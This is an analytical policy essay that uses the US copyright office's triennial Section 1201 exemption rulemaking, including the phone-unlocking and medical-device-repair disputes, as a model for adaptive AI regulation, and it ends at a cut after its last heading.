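# Recurring exemption rulemaking as a template for adaptive AI rules

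## What a recurring exemption process is and why it might suit AI rules

A recurring exemption process keeps a general legal requirement or ban in force while an authority grants temporary exemptions of limited scope, which expire or come up for renewal on a schedule. Legislators have included such processes in laws on copyright, electronics, pesticides, aviation and road vehicles. The best known is a US copyright rulemaking in which officials decide every three years on exemptions from a ban on breaking digital locks. Congress intended it as a "fail-safe" for lawful uses that the ban might cut off, according to *Unbalanced Interests*, a report from New York University's Engelberg Center.

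Legislators write AI laws around what AI systems can do at the time. Those capabilities change within months, while most legislatures take years to return to a statute. A scheduled exemption process might keep the laws' obligations current in between.

### A worked example

Suppose a country bans wood-fired ovens in its cities because of the soot. The ban applies to everyone from the first day, but the same law requires the environment agency to consider exemptions every three years.

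An association of bakers petitions to keep small ovens with filters, saying that no electric oven can bake their bread. It submits baking trials and quotes for refitting a shop. A residents' group responds with soot measurements from streets near bakeries, and a firm that makes electric ovens sends its own test results. The agency stops accepting evidence on a date fixed in advance, called the record cut-off, and any later evidence has to wait for the next round.

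The agency then grants less than the bakers wanted. It lets existing bakeries, but not new ones, run filtered ovens for three years, and it publishes its reasons. After three years, the ban applies to the bakers again unless they have won a renewal. If nobody objects, the agency might renew the permission on a short form. But if the oven maker can now show that its product bakes the same loaf, the bakers have to argue their case again from the start.

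The process is attractive because the rule changed with oven technology even though the legislature did nothing after passing the ban. This was possible because people with a stake in the rule had a set date to present evidence.

### What the designer has to choose

Small changes in the drafting, such as when bakers can apply, would have changed who won. Fixed rounds bring all the parties in at once, so the residents know when to appear, but a baker who misses the window waits three years. If bakers can apply at any time, one with an urgent problem doesn't have to wait for a round, but the residents have to watch for filings all year.

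The process also sets an evidentiary burden, meaning who must prove what, and to what standard. If there is too little evidence, the ban applies to the bakers when they carry the burden, but they keep their ovens when the agency carries it. Where nobody knows much yet, the choice of who carries the burden can settle most cases by itself.

The expiry default, which governs what happens when the end date arrives without a decision, is probably more than a technicality. If the exemption lapses, the bakers have a strong reason to file early and completely. If it continues until the agency decides, they benefit from delay, and a three-year permission can continue past its end date for as long as the agency has a backlog.

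An exemption can also cover a class (all existing bakeries with filters) or a single named applicant, in which case it is a waiver. A class exemption helps bakers who never filed anything, so each of them would rather let somebody else pay for the petition. A waiver gives its holder an edge over competitors, so firms will happily pay for one. It also lets the agency attach conditions to one applicant and watch what happens. The cost is suspicion. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, warns that excusing some parties and not others can create the appearance or the reality of bias. ACUS wants agencies to treat similar applicants alike, announce how long each permission lasts and explain their decisions in writing. It also advises an agency that keeps approving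 similar waivers to consider revising the rule itself. (ACUS draws the terms differently: it speaks of a waiver where Congress has expressly authorised the agency to excuse someone, and of an exemption where the authority is only implicit.)

It also matters whether the decision-maker is a technical agency, a minister or a body whose main job is to promote the industry in question. Courts can then review the decision. A court that checks only whether the agency stayed within its powers and gave reasons will rarely overturn the decision. If the court weighs the evidence again, the losers get a second chance, and the agency has a reason to move slowly and add unnecessary material to its record.

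### Loosening and tightening

The agency in the example could never have made the ban stricter, because an exemption can only reduce what a rule requires. If scientists discovered that electric ovens also give off something harmful, no petition could extend the rule to cover it. The agency could refuse to renew an exemption or attach harsher conditions to the renewal, but the bakers would then face at most the original obligation.

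AI obligations may need to be loosened or tightened over time. A duty to have a person check every output of a tool could stop being worthwhile once the tool outperforms the checker, and an exemption would solve that problem. Other developments may call for stricter rules. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, that the model meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own framework for dangerous capabilities. Expert testers ran the model without its production safeguards and found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run arbitrary code in hardened web browsers. An authority that could only grant exemptions could not act on that finding unless an existing obligation covered it.

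One way around this is to start with a very strict obligation and loosen it through exemptions. Every new capability then begins under the strict rule, and developers must provide evidence to be exempted. But legislators have to write a ban broad enough to cover things they have not foreseen. The ban will delay harmless uses until somebody wins a petition, and the firms with the most lawyers will get exemptions first.

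The other way is to use a separate mechanism, usually a review clause, which requires an authority to reassess the law at set intervals and may also let it change the law. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending. This review involves no petitions or exemptions, but it can lead to additions to the lists.

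### How fast the facts move

A three-year cycle is fine for ovens but may be too slow for AI. The clearest evidence is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems written by professors and postdoctoral researchers and released by Epoch AI on 11 July 2025. *Import AI 420* (Clark, 2025) noted that the best systems scored in single digits and that all the models together had solved only three problems, each time by relying on correct but unjustified assumptions. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), put the best launch score at about 5%, while *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. In September 2026, fourteen months after the release, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

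The two scores being compared come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision corrected twelve problems and removed seven. The revision explains very little of the rise. Even if all nineteen problems had been impossible as first written, solving three of the remaining 31 would still be a score of less than 10%.

Experts did not expect this. According to 量子位, Epoch AI's website had suggested that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected even the easier Tier 3 problems to take AI several years to solve. An official who must predict a rule's effects over the next three years is unlikely to do better. Progress is also uneven, which makes it hard to tie a rule to a general level of capability. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 2 of 68 problems in a newer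 set that draws on open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires computer-checkable proofs.

Cost matters as much as peak ability, since it determines how many people can use a capability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

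The exact rate is debatable. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and the rate varies by task, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The difference hardly matters for rulemaking, because over a three-year cycle a capability becomes 125 times cheaper at 5-fold a year and about 2,200 times cheaper at 13-fold. (Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score and more slowly later, so neither figure is a forecast for any one capability.) An exemption that an agency granted because only a few rich laboratories could afford the exempted conduct would be out of date long before it expired.

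### Four yardsticks

Processes from fields as different as pesticides and copyright are easier to compare if we ask the same questions of each: who takes part, who must prove what, who gains influence over the outcome, and how quickly the rules respond to changes in technology.

Participation means who actually files, which can differ a lot from who is allowed to. A process does well if filings come from both the people burdened by the obligation and the people an exemption would harm, and if a small group can file without hiring a law firm. It does badly if the same few organisations supply most of the record every time, even if the rules let anyone file.

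The burden of proof should fall on whoever can get the evidence, at a standard that evidence can meet. The classic failure is a ban that also blocks the research needed to challenge it. The opposite failure is a renewal so easy that the end date has no effect. AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence about their systems, and it goes out of date. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the EU AI Act for relying largely on reports that developers file before a product reaches the market, because much of the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) appears only once people use them. A petition round would have the same problem unless it required developers to disclose what they had learned since release.

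Capture means that a process systematically serves a regulated or well-organised group over the purpose of the law. It is the hardest of the four to measure. An industry that wins nine petitions out of ten may have captured the agency, or it may have made good arguments. Better tests are whether the agency's decisions change when the evidence does, whether it ever turns down a regular petitioner, and whether it keeps renewing exemptions for firms that have made no effort to comply. Capture can also work against exemptions, when established firms oppose every petition that would let a rival in.

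Responsiveness is how quickly and accurately a process changes the rules after the facts change. Suppose rounds come every T years and new rules take effect D years after the record cut-off. If a fact changes at a random time, the average delay is T/2 years until the next cut-off, plus D years until the new rules take effect. With three-year rounds and half a year of deliberation, the average delay is two years and the longest is three and a half. Yearly rounds reduce the average to one year. Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in not much more than a year.

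Holding rounds every few months would tend to reduce participation, because each round takes money and time, and groups without permanent legal staff drop out first. Low participation makes regulatory capture easier. The same trade-off appears in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which argues that ordinary US rulemaking is too slow for AI and that an AI agency would have to review its rules often. It points out that the agency could move much faster by using the exceptions for military, foreign affairs and emergency rules, which save time by skipping the public comment period.

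One possible solution is to have specific events trigger a review. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national AI policies on a five-step scale. It gives the second-highest grade to countries with a clear process for regular review, and the highest to those that also define particular technical advances that trigger one. A country with a well-run three-year review cycle but no such triggers would therefore miss the top grade, which seems right.

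### Who has proposed this for AI

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to grant exemptions from AI obligations through a recurring public round like the one in copyright law, so the idea is mostly an analogy. The closest legislation is the SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill that would let AI companies apply individually for renewable waivers of federal rules.

Some researchers have called for the other half of the idea, AI rules with built-in expiry or review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows from an aviation standard that lists the events after which a software tool must qualify again. It argues that every AI governance document should likewise state which events end its validity, how often it must be rechecked even if none of them occur, and who must recheck it. It concludes that no current AI instrument does this and that the default is "implicit permanent validity".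 *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for reviews linked to risk and capability thresholds. Neither work proposes a right to petition.

The idea of planning for rules to be revised is older outside AI. *Planned Adaptive Regulation Summary Report* (2018), from a conference held by the risk-policy organisation IRGC, uses "planned adaptive regulation" for any regulation that includes a plan for its own future review and revision. Craig and Ruhl's *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (2014) argued that administrative law has to change before agencies can adjust their measures step by step as new information comes in. The practice is uncommon. McCray, Oye and Petersen's *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010) surveyed US health, safety and environmental programmes and identified five that try to update their rules routinely, including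 programmes on air pollution, airplane safety and drug safety. According to its abstract, reprinted in IRGC's *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2015), those five both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and take steps to produce that knowledge. A petition process leaves the work of producing knowledge to whoever can afford to file a petition.

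## The US copyright rulemaking held every three years

Congress created the rulemaking in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 of the act makes it illegal to break a digital lock, which is any technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Examples include the encryption on a film disc and a software lock on a tractor. People can violate this ban without infringing anyone's copyright.

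A media studies professor who wants to show short film clips in class can copy them under fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as teaching and criticism. But if the film is on an encrypted disc, she has to break the encryption first, which is illegal without an exemption.

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the act, including ones for libraries, law enforcement, encryption research and security testing. It left other lawful uses to the rulemaking rather than adding a general exemption for fair use.

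### Who decides and what petitioners must prove

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, runs the proceeding and recommends which exemptions to grant after consulting the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, then issues the rule. According to the Engelberg Center, a Librarian has reversed a Register's recommendation only once. In 2010 the Register wanted to refuse an exemption for blind people who use text-to-speech software on locked e-books, and the Librarian granted it.

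A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026 would end the Library's supervision of the Office, give several powers directly to the Register and make the Register a presidential appointee. If the power over exemptions moved too, the Register, who now recommends them, would also have the final word. Mullin (2026) objects to the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, fearing that it would make the Office more political. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports exemptions in these rounds.

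Under the act, users seeking an exemption must establish that the ban harms their ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within the next three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round. A petitioner therefore has to win a legal argument that the use would be lawful once the access control is bypassed, and a factual argument that the ban is what hinders that use.

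The Office also weighs several factors that Congress listed:

- how available the works are for use
- how available they are for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education
- how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research
- how breaking the locks would affect the market for the works or their value
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

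Petitioners must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in US civil cases, which means showing that it is more likely right than wrong. They can argue from forecasts because the test covers harm that is likely but has not happened yet. A similar test for AI obligations would let researchers petition about a system they expect to need access to next year.

The standard is fairly modest, but petitioners carry the whole evidentiary burden. Although the Office has the authority to investigate, it wrote in its 2017 study of Section 1201 that most evidence would keep coming from supporters of exemptions, "who are usually in the best position to provide it." The professor is in that position because she knows which clips she can't show. But supporters are less able to show how much money a manufacturer would lose if customers could open its locks, which the manufacturer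 knows best.

The Librarian can lift the ban on breaking a lock, but not the act's separate ban on supplying tools for breaking locks. A farmer with an exemption may open the tractor's software, but the exemption doesn't protect a company that sells the farmer a tool for doing so. Exemptions are therefore probably most useful to people with the skill to do the work themselves.

### The tenth round, step by step

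The current round opened on 9 June 2026, when the Office called for petitions. Anyone could file until 24 August. A petition for a new exemption only has to describe briefly which works people want to open, what devices or services hold them, who wants access, for what purpose and what is stopping them. Petitioners don't have to draft legal text, and the Office asks them not to send their full evidence yet. Anyone who wanted to keep an existing exemption filed a different form by the same date. The Office then took comments on renewal requests until 28 September.

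The U.S. Copyright Office published its proposed rule on 28 October. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 renewal petitions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing all existing exemptions but one. The exception, which lets people access the software of medical devices to repair them, must now go through the full rulemaking process because manufacturers and others opposed it with new evidence. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the Office also received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions. The Office grouped these and the contested renewal into ten classes.

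Comments on the ten classes come in three rounds. Supporters must submit their complete case by 7 December 2026, and opponents have until 22 February 2027 to respond. Supporters may then reply by 22 March, but they can't raise new issues or bring new evidence. Each class requires a separate comment, which can be up to 5,000 characters in the short form or 25 pages in the long form.

The Office then holds virtual hearings in the spring on points that the written record leaves unclear. Participants may give demonstrations but may not present new arguments. The Office can also send written questions to particular participants, and it allows private meetings for a limited period after the hearings. Finally, the Register consults NTIA and writes the recommendation, and the Librarian issues a rule that should run from October 2027 to October 2030.

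Supporters of an exemption have to submit all their evidence more than ten months before the rule begins and almost four years before it ends. They have to do this before they see any of their opponents' evidence. A person who first ran into a digital lock in September 2026 was too late for the tenth round, because petitions had closed in August. Any exemption from the eleventh round would not start until October 2030.

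### Who turns up

Michael Weinberg, executive director of the Engelberg Center, wrote its study *Unbalanced Interests* to measure the burden the process places on the public. He listed every participant in the 2024 round, sorted them by type and side, and noted whether each had a direct financial interest in the outcome. He then looked for lawsuits that included a claim under the ban.

Weinberg wants Congress to narrow or abolish the ban, and his own study lists him among the supporters of exemptions in the rulemaking. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and readers can check them because the study names all the participants. But some of the coding is debatable. For example, the study codes the American Farm Bureau Federation as having no direct financial interest, although its members would presumably save money if they could repair their own tractors.

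Of the 96 participants, 78 supported exemptions and 18 opposed them. Only 16 of the 78 supporters had a direct financial interest, compared with 16 of the 18 opponents. Reclassifying a few participants would not eliminate the imbalance. The supporters included 20 individual academics (a few of whom wanted an exemption for AI research), 15 advocacy groups and two federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Fourteen of the opponents were trade associations for industries such as film, music, publishing, cars and medical devices.

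As with the bakers' class exemption, most people who benefit leave the work to somebody else, here usually a university or a charity. Seven legal clinics, nearly all at law schools, represented clients for free. Together, the participants filed more than 1,000 pages and attended three days of hearings.

The study counts clinics separately from the clients they represent, which inflates the larger side, and it gives the Motion Picture Association the same weight as an anonymous commenter. Its numbers therefore don't show that supporters had four times the resources of their opponents. Weinberg's estimate that each round takes thousands of hours of unpaid work is plausible for a record of this size, but he inferred it without surveying anyone's hours.

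On the other side of the ledger, Weinberg found 34 lawsuits that included a claim under the ban. He judged that only 12 had a reasonable connection to its purpose. Eight of the 12 were about unlicensed use of expensive engineering software and four were about photographs. All 12 also included ordinary claims of copyright infringement, so the plaintiffs could have sued without the ban. The study is careless with some details here. Its text starts the counting period in October 2018 and its appendix in October 2021, and it credits one software company, Dassault Systèmes, with five suits in one place and six in another. (The list of cases in the appendix has five.)

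Weinberg concludes that the country spends far more on granting exemptions than rights holders gain from the ban. The lawsuits support this less strongly than the participation counts do, because a law can change behaviour without anyone going to court. A university's lawyers, for example, are unlikely to approve a project that is illegal on its face, even if lawsuits are rare. If the ban deters pirates in the same way, some of its benefit would never appear in court records. The lawful uses that people gave up because of the ban also go unrecorded. Weinberg doesn't try to count them, and nobody knows whether they outnumber any acts of piracy the ban deterred.

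### What the burden does to petitioners

Even petitioners who win repeatedly have to return in later rounds. The Register rejected one request for access to films on DVD in 2000 and five more in 2003. In 2006 the Register accepted one, for professors who compile clips from a college library, and rejected two others. Documentary makers first asked for their own exemption in the round that ended in 2010, won it, and returned in 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021. Film and music industry groups and the organisations behind disc encryption opposed them every time until 2024, when nobody objected.

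More than 70 companies, organisations and individuals filed over 1,200 pages of comments on this single exemption between 2010 and 2021, according to the Engelberg Center. The dispute was about using short clips for criticism or commentary, which is close to the textbook case of fair use. The filmmakers' requests kept up with technology. They asked for access to DVDs in 2010, added Blu-ray discs in 2012 and included streamed video by 2015. But the filmmakers had to update the exemption themselves, one petition at a time, with a law clinic's help.

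Petitioners who can't sustain this kind of effort lose. FloSports, which streams sports events, petitioned in September 2020 for an exemption for recording livestreamed sport. It supplied the information the Office's form requested but took no part in the evidence rounds that followed. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control of their software, filed a supporting comment signed by 230 people. The Register found the proposed class "insufficiently clear" and recommended against it in 2021 without examining it further.

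Weinberg blames the Office for not investigating, but it would have been odd for the Register to recommend a rule on that record. The bigger problem is the design of the process. The petition is only a short description and the evidence comes months later, so a petitioner who stops after the first step has proved nothing, even if the idea is good. Whether FloSports deserved an exemption is unknown because nobody examined the question.

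An exemption can also end without any argument, because nobody asks to renew it. Until 2024, players with physical disabilities could break the locks on video games to use alternative controllers or software. Nobody filed to renew the exemption in the summer of 2023. That October, the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except this one. The exemption is not on the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, the list of exemptions that people could ask to renew in 2026.

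Weinberg thinks no public interest group had the capacity to file. The people the exemption was meant for may not have known about the deadline, or few people may have been using the exemption. The Office had no good way to find out, because when exemptions expire by default, a missed deadline looks the same as a lack of need. Anyone who wants the exemption back has to petition for it as if it were new, with a full set of evidence.

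### Longer and longer rules

The early rounds gave petitioners very little. Bill Herman and Oscar Gandy's *Catch 1201* (2006), the first content analysis of the process, covered the rounds of 2000 and 2003 and was sharply critical. The entire list of exemptions in 2000 was 35 words long. Copyright lawyer Jonathan Band has counted the words in every rule up to 2021.

| Round | Words in the exemptions | Exempted classes | Average words per class |
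|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 35 | 2 | 17.5 |
| 2003 | 239 | 4 | 60 |
| 2006 | 567 | 6 | 95 |
| 2010 | 961 | 6 | 160 |
| 2012 | 1,172 | 5 | 234 |
| 2015 | 2,290 | 10 | 229 |
| 2018 | 2,494 | 14 | 178 |
| 2021 | 4,308 | 21 | 205 |

The rule became about 123 times longer in 21 years. Band says this happened because digital locks spread to more kinds of products, so more people needed exemptions, and because the Office tries to satisfy both sides by adding conditions. He argues that the growing complexity favours those who can pay for help understanding it, and that clinics and advocacy groups only partly offset that advantage. Band openly sides with users and would like the Office to ignore rights holders' warnings and write exemptions that people can follow without a lawyer.

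The table supports the first explanation better than the second, at least for the later rounds. The average exemption grew about thirteenfold in length between 2000 and 2012 but was slightly shorter in 2021 than in 2012. Almost all of the growth in total length since 2012 comes from the number of classes. Band credits the Office with some deliberate pruning, such as cutting the exemption for film clips from 958 words to 450 in 2018. But new exemptions still seem to start out long, as the two added in 2021 for text and data mining (computer analysis of large collections of books or films) total 756 words.

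The list has barely grown since Band's last count. The Office's renewal list for 2026 has 27 entries, but six of them cover different uses of film excerpts, which Band counted as one class. Combining those six leaves 22 classes, one more than in 2021.

### Streamlined renewal

Before 2018, supporters of an existing exemption had to prove their case from scratch in every round. In the 2015 round, the Copyright Office received more than 40,000 written comments (Price, 2015, *U.S. Copyright Office Will Publish Final Rule on DMCA Exemptions Tomorrow*). In its 2017 study, the Office concluded that it could renew an exemption on the evidence from earlier rounds, as long as that evidence was still reliable. Since the 2018 round, it has used a short procedure called streamlined renewal.

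A renewal petition needs only a paragraph or two explaining why people still need the exemption. One petitioner also has to sign a declaration, based on personal knowledge, that the need continues and that nothing material has changed in the facts or the law. Anyone who can honestly sign the declaration may file, even if they have not taken part in the rulemaking before. The exemption is renewed unless someone presents what the Copyright Office calls "meaningful opposition".

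That phrase shifts much of the burden to the opponents, who have to point to new legal or factual developments that cast doubt on the old record, such as a court ruling, a new technology or a new business model. Opinions and speculation don't count. In 2020 the Office dismissed an opponent who complained that the petitioners' arguments were too thin but offered no evidence that anything had changed.

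The procedure has made life easier for people who already have an exemption. Weinberg (2026), in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, describes applying in August to renew an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers break digital locks in order to use other companies' printing materials. Nobody opposed him, and on 28 October he was able to report that the Office planned to renew it. Many opponents have stopped contesting renewals altogether, according to the Engelberg Center. After the proposed rule in the last round, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) received only about 50 submissions. The fall from 40,000 has other causes too, since online campaigns generated many of the comments in 2015. (One repair website collected 1,565 comments on the documentary exemption alone.)

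Renewal doesn't help people who are asking for an exemption for the first time. They still face three rounds of evidence, as does anyone who wants to change even one condition of an existing exemption, because the Office only renews exemptions unchanged. Sometimes the existing wording is flexible enough. In this rulemaking, the Association of American Publishers raised concerns about the 2021 exemptions for text and data mining. According to Gayed, the Office replied that these exemptions already allow researchers at nonprofit institutions to break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. Where the wording is too narrow, people have to wait for the next rulemaking and start again.

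An exemption also still lapses if nobody files to renew it. This happened to the exemption for disabled players in 2024, when the short procedure was already in its third round, though the form takes only a paragraph or two. Weinberg proposes that Congress make clear that the Office can propose renewals itself and let opponents object. By his count, that would have cut participants in the 2024 round from 96 to 63, and it would have given the players' exemption a chance of renewal. It would also remove the only regular check on whether anyone still uses an exemption.

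That check is already weak. The exemption for film clips in multimedia e-books was renewed in 2018 and 2021 on nearly identical petitions, which said in general terms that one professor was still working on a series of e-books. In 2023 the Office suggested that next time the petitioners describe the professor's progress or find somebody else who relied on the exemption. It recommended renewal anyway, and the exemption was on the list again in 2026. In this round's opening notice, the Office only suggested that petitioners with old exemptions send recent evidence.

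By contrast, opponents with new evidence have a lot of leverage. They can send an exemption back to the full process, as happened with medical device repair, and its supporters must then rebuild their case within weeks. This year they had 40 days between the proposed rule and the deadline for evidence. Manufacturers are well placed to supply new evidence because they know more than anyone else about how their own products and locks have changed.

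If nobody objects to renewing an exemption, the evidence behind it can become very old. In its notice, the Copyright Office refers petitioners to the records of 2015, 2018, 2021 or 2024, depending on when it first recommended the exemption. An exemption renewed in 2027 could rest on evidence from 2015 and stay in force until 2030. This is probably harmless for film clips, because a DVD works the same way as it did in 2015. Petitioners would find it much harder to swear that nothing material had changed about an AI system, even after one three-year round.

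## Phone unlocking and medical device repair: two contested copyright exemptions

Most copyright exemptions now carry over from one round to the next without opposition. But for phone unlocking and medical device repair, industries that benefit from the digital locks asked the Copyright Office to keep the ban on breaking them. The Office narrowed the phone exemption in 2012, and Congress reversed that decision two years later. The medical exemption survived five years of opposition, including a lawsuit, before the Office reopened it in October 2026.

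### Unlocking phones

American carriers used to sell phones at a discount and lock them to their own networks. Customers who wanted to take a phone to another carrier had to break the lock or persuade the first carrier to remove it. In November 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for people who broke the lock to connect lawfully to another network. The Register of Copyrights had reasoned that carriers used the locks to keep customers, not to protect the copyright in a phone's software.

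The Librarian renewed the exemption in July 2010, this time for used phones only. The next rule took effect on 28 October 2012 and covered only phones acquired by 26 January 2013, 90 days later. Anyone who bought a locked phone after that date needed the carrier's permission to unlock it.

The Register relied partly on evidence about the phone market. CTIA, the carriers' trade association, argued that the largest carriers published generous unlocking policies and that shops sold plenty of unlocked phones, many of them cheap. The Register concluded that buyers of new phones had good alternatives to breaking a lock. People who already owned a locked phone had less choice, so the rule still protected them.

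The law had also become less certain. The Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it to use it, and supporters of unlocking relied on that right. But in September 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *Vernor v. Autodesk* that customers who accept a restrictive licence might not own their copy, so the Register could no longer say that everyone who unlocked a phone was acting lawfully.

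The market evidence was weaker than the legal point because it described policies that carriers had chosen and could change. NTIA, which advises the Register, wanted to keep the exemption for new phones too. It didn't think people should have to ask a carrier's permission or buy a second phone.

In January 2013 Sina Khanifar, an entrepreneur who had run a phone-unlocking business, started a petition on the White House website. It drew 114,322 signatures, enough to require an official reply, and on 4 March the White House sided with the petitioners. Congress then passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2014. The act restored the 2010 exemption's wording and also let owners ask somebody else to unlock their phones, as most people need to do.

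Congress acted about eighteen months after new phones lost their protection. This was slow, but still faster than the rulemaking, whose next round didn't produce a rule until October 2015. Congress had created the rulemaking so that it wouldn't have to keep revising the statute, but in this case it did so anyway. Few other groups could get Congress to step in this way. Phone owners are most of the population, whereas the disabled players who lost their video game exemption in 2024 had nobody to file a short form for them.

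The act did not make the phone-unlocking exemption permanent. Congress left later rulemakings to the Librarian of Congress, so supporters have had to keep requesting it. The Register's recommendation (U.S. Copyright Office, 2021) has a chapter on phone unlocking, and the exemption was among those up for renewal in 2026.

Today's streamlined renewal would probably not have prevented the cut to the phone unlocking exemption. CTIA could have shown the required material change, since the *Vernor* ruling came out after the 2010 rule and the market for unlocked phones had grown. The Office would then have sent the exemption through the full process, as it has now done with medical device repair.

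### Repairing medical devices

A hospital that owns a scanner may have to get past a software lock to repair it. Independent companies compete with manufacturers to provide repairs, often at lower prices. Two of them, Summit Imaging and Transtate Equipment, petitioned for an exemption in the round that opened in June 2020, according to the trade magazine TechNation. They wanted to break locks so they could diagnose, maintain and repair devices, and read the manuals and service files stored on them. Opponents replied that hospitals could already get enough authorised repair.

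CTIA had won with a similar argument about phones, but the Register rejected this one. In the October 2021 recommendation, the Register applied the four factors that US law uses to judge fair use. The Register considered repair a new purpose for software written to run the machine. The software was functional rather than expressive, which also favoured the repairers. They needed access to whole programs, but only to the extent the repair required. The Register saw little risk to sales of the software, because manufacturers sold it with the device and it had no separate value.

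The last finding drew on a statement from one of the two trade associations opposing the exemption, which had told the Office that "there is no independent market" for imaging software apart from the devices. The Register relied on conclusions about other kinds of equipment from earlier rounds to find that repair was a new purpose. Nobody had given the Office a detailed account of which programs a scanner contains and how manufacturers license them.

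Manufacturers also argued that the exemption was dangerous because independent technicians might weaken a device's security. The Copyright Office has no expertise in device security, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does. During the next round, Suzanne Schwartz, who directs an FDA office for partnerships and technology, wrote to the Copyright Office that the FDA supported renewal as long as people broke locks only to get the data they needed for diagnosis, maintenance or repair (*Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption*, 2024). The FDA would not support breaking locks to modify a device (Kerwin, 2024, *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption*).

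Kerwin is general counsel of IAMERS, an association of companies that resell and service medical equipment, so he has an interest in the outcome. But the Register relied on the same advice. In her October 2024 recommendation, she noted that the FDA did not share the opponents' view that the exemption would threaten device safety and effectiveness.

### Five years of litigation

In February 2022 two trade groups for device manufacturers, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA) and AdvaMed, sued the Library of Congress. They argued mainly that the Librarian had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies' rules in court. The district court dismissed the case in March 2023 without deciding whether repair was fair use. It held that the Library is part of Congress, which the act doesn't treat as an agency.

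The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed the dismissal on 7 June 2024, by a vote of two to one according to the Free State Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Affirms APA Reviewability of Copyright Exemptions Rules* (2024). The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act covers the exemption rules just as it covers other copyright rules. AdvaMed welcomed the ruling as a return of accountability and accused "unregulated repair companies" of hacking into life-saving devices. The ruling also helps users, who can now sue on the same basis if the Librarian rejects their petitions. Reid (2024), in *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking*, thinks courts should be able to review these decisions and notes that the government didn't try to overturn the ruling.

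While the appeal was pending, the exemption came up for renewal. MITA, AdvaMed and others opposed renewal, citing a new Supreme Court decision, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), which held that a commercial use is less likely to be fair if it serves the same purpose as the original work. They told the Office that manufacturers and repairers use the software for the same purpose, to make the device work. The Register was not persuaded that the 2021 analysis had become unsound, and the Librarian renewed the exemption in October 2024.

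That argument hurt the associations when they returned to court. Judge Beryl Howell of the district court ruled for the Library in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025), and the associations appealed. They now argued that devices contain separate programs that manufacturers write for repair and license for a fee. A technician who uses such a program for repair, they said, isn't giving it a new purpose, and the manufacturer loses a sale.

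At the May 2026 hearing, the judges suggested that it was too late to narrow the case to repair tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Med Tech Groups' Device Exemption Challenge Meets Wary Court* (2026). Weld (2026) reported in *Med Device Groups 'Overshot' In Fair Use Args, Judge Says* that one judge thought the medical device groups might have gone too far by also attacking access to the software that merely runs the machines.

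The D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption on 1 September 2026. Its opinion, reprinted in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), rests largely on what the associations had failed to tell the Copyright Office. The judges found that comments in the rulemaking had mentioned a distinction between operating software and repair software only vaguely and without evidence. In the 2024 round, both associations had in fact described the software as having a single purpose.

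The judges asked only whether the Librarian had considered the relevant factors and reached a reasonable decision on the record. They did not hold that repairing a scanner is fair use. If the manufacturers added stronger evidence to the record, the Librarian might reasonably decide differently.

### The new evidence

The manufacturers had until 28 September, less than four weeks after the ruling, to comment on renewals for the tenth round.

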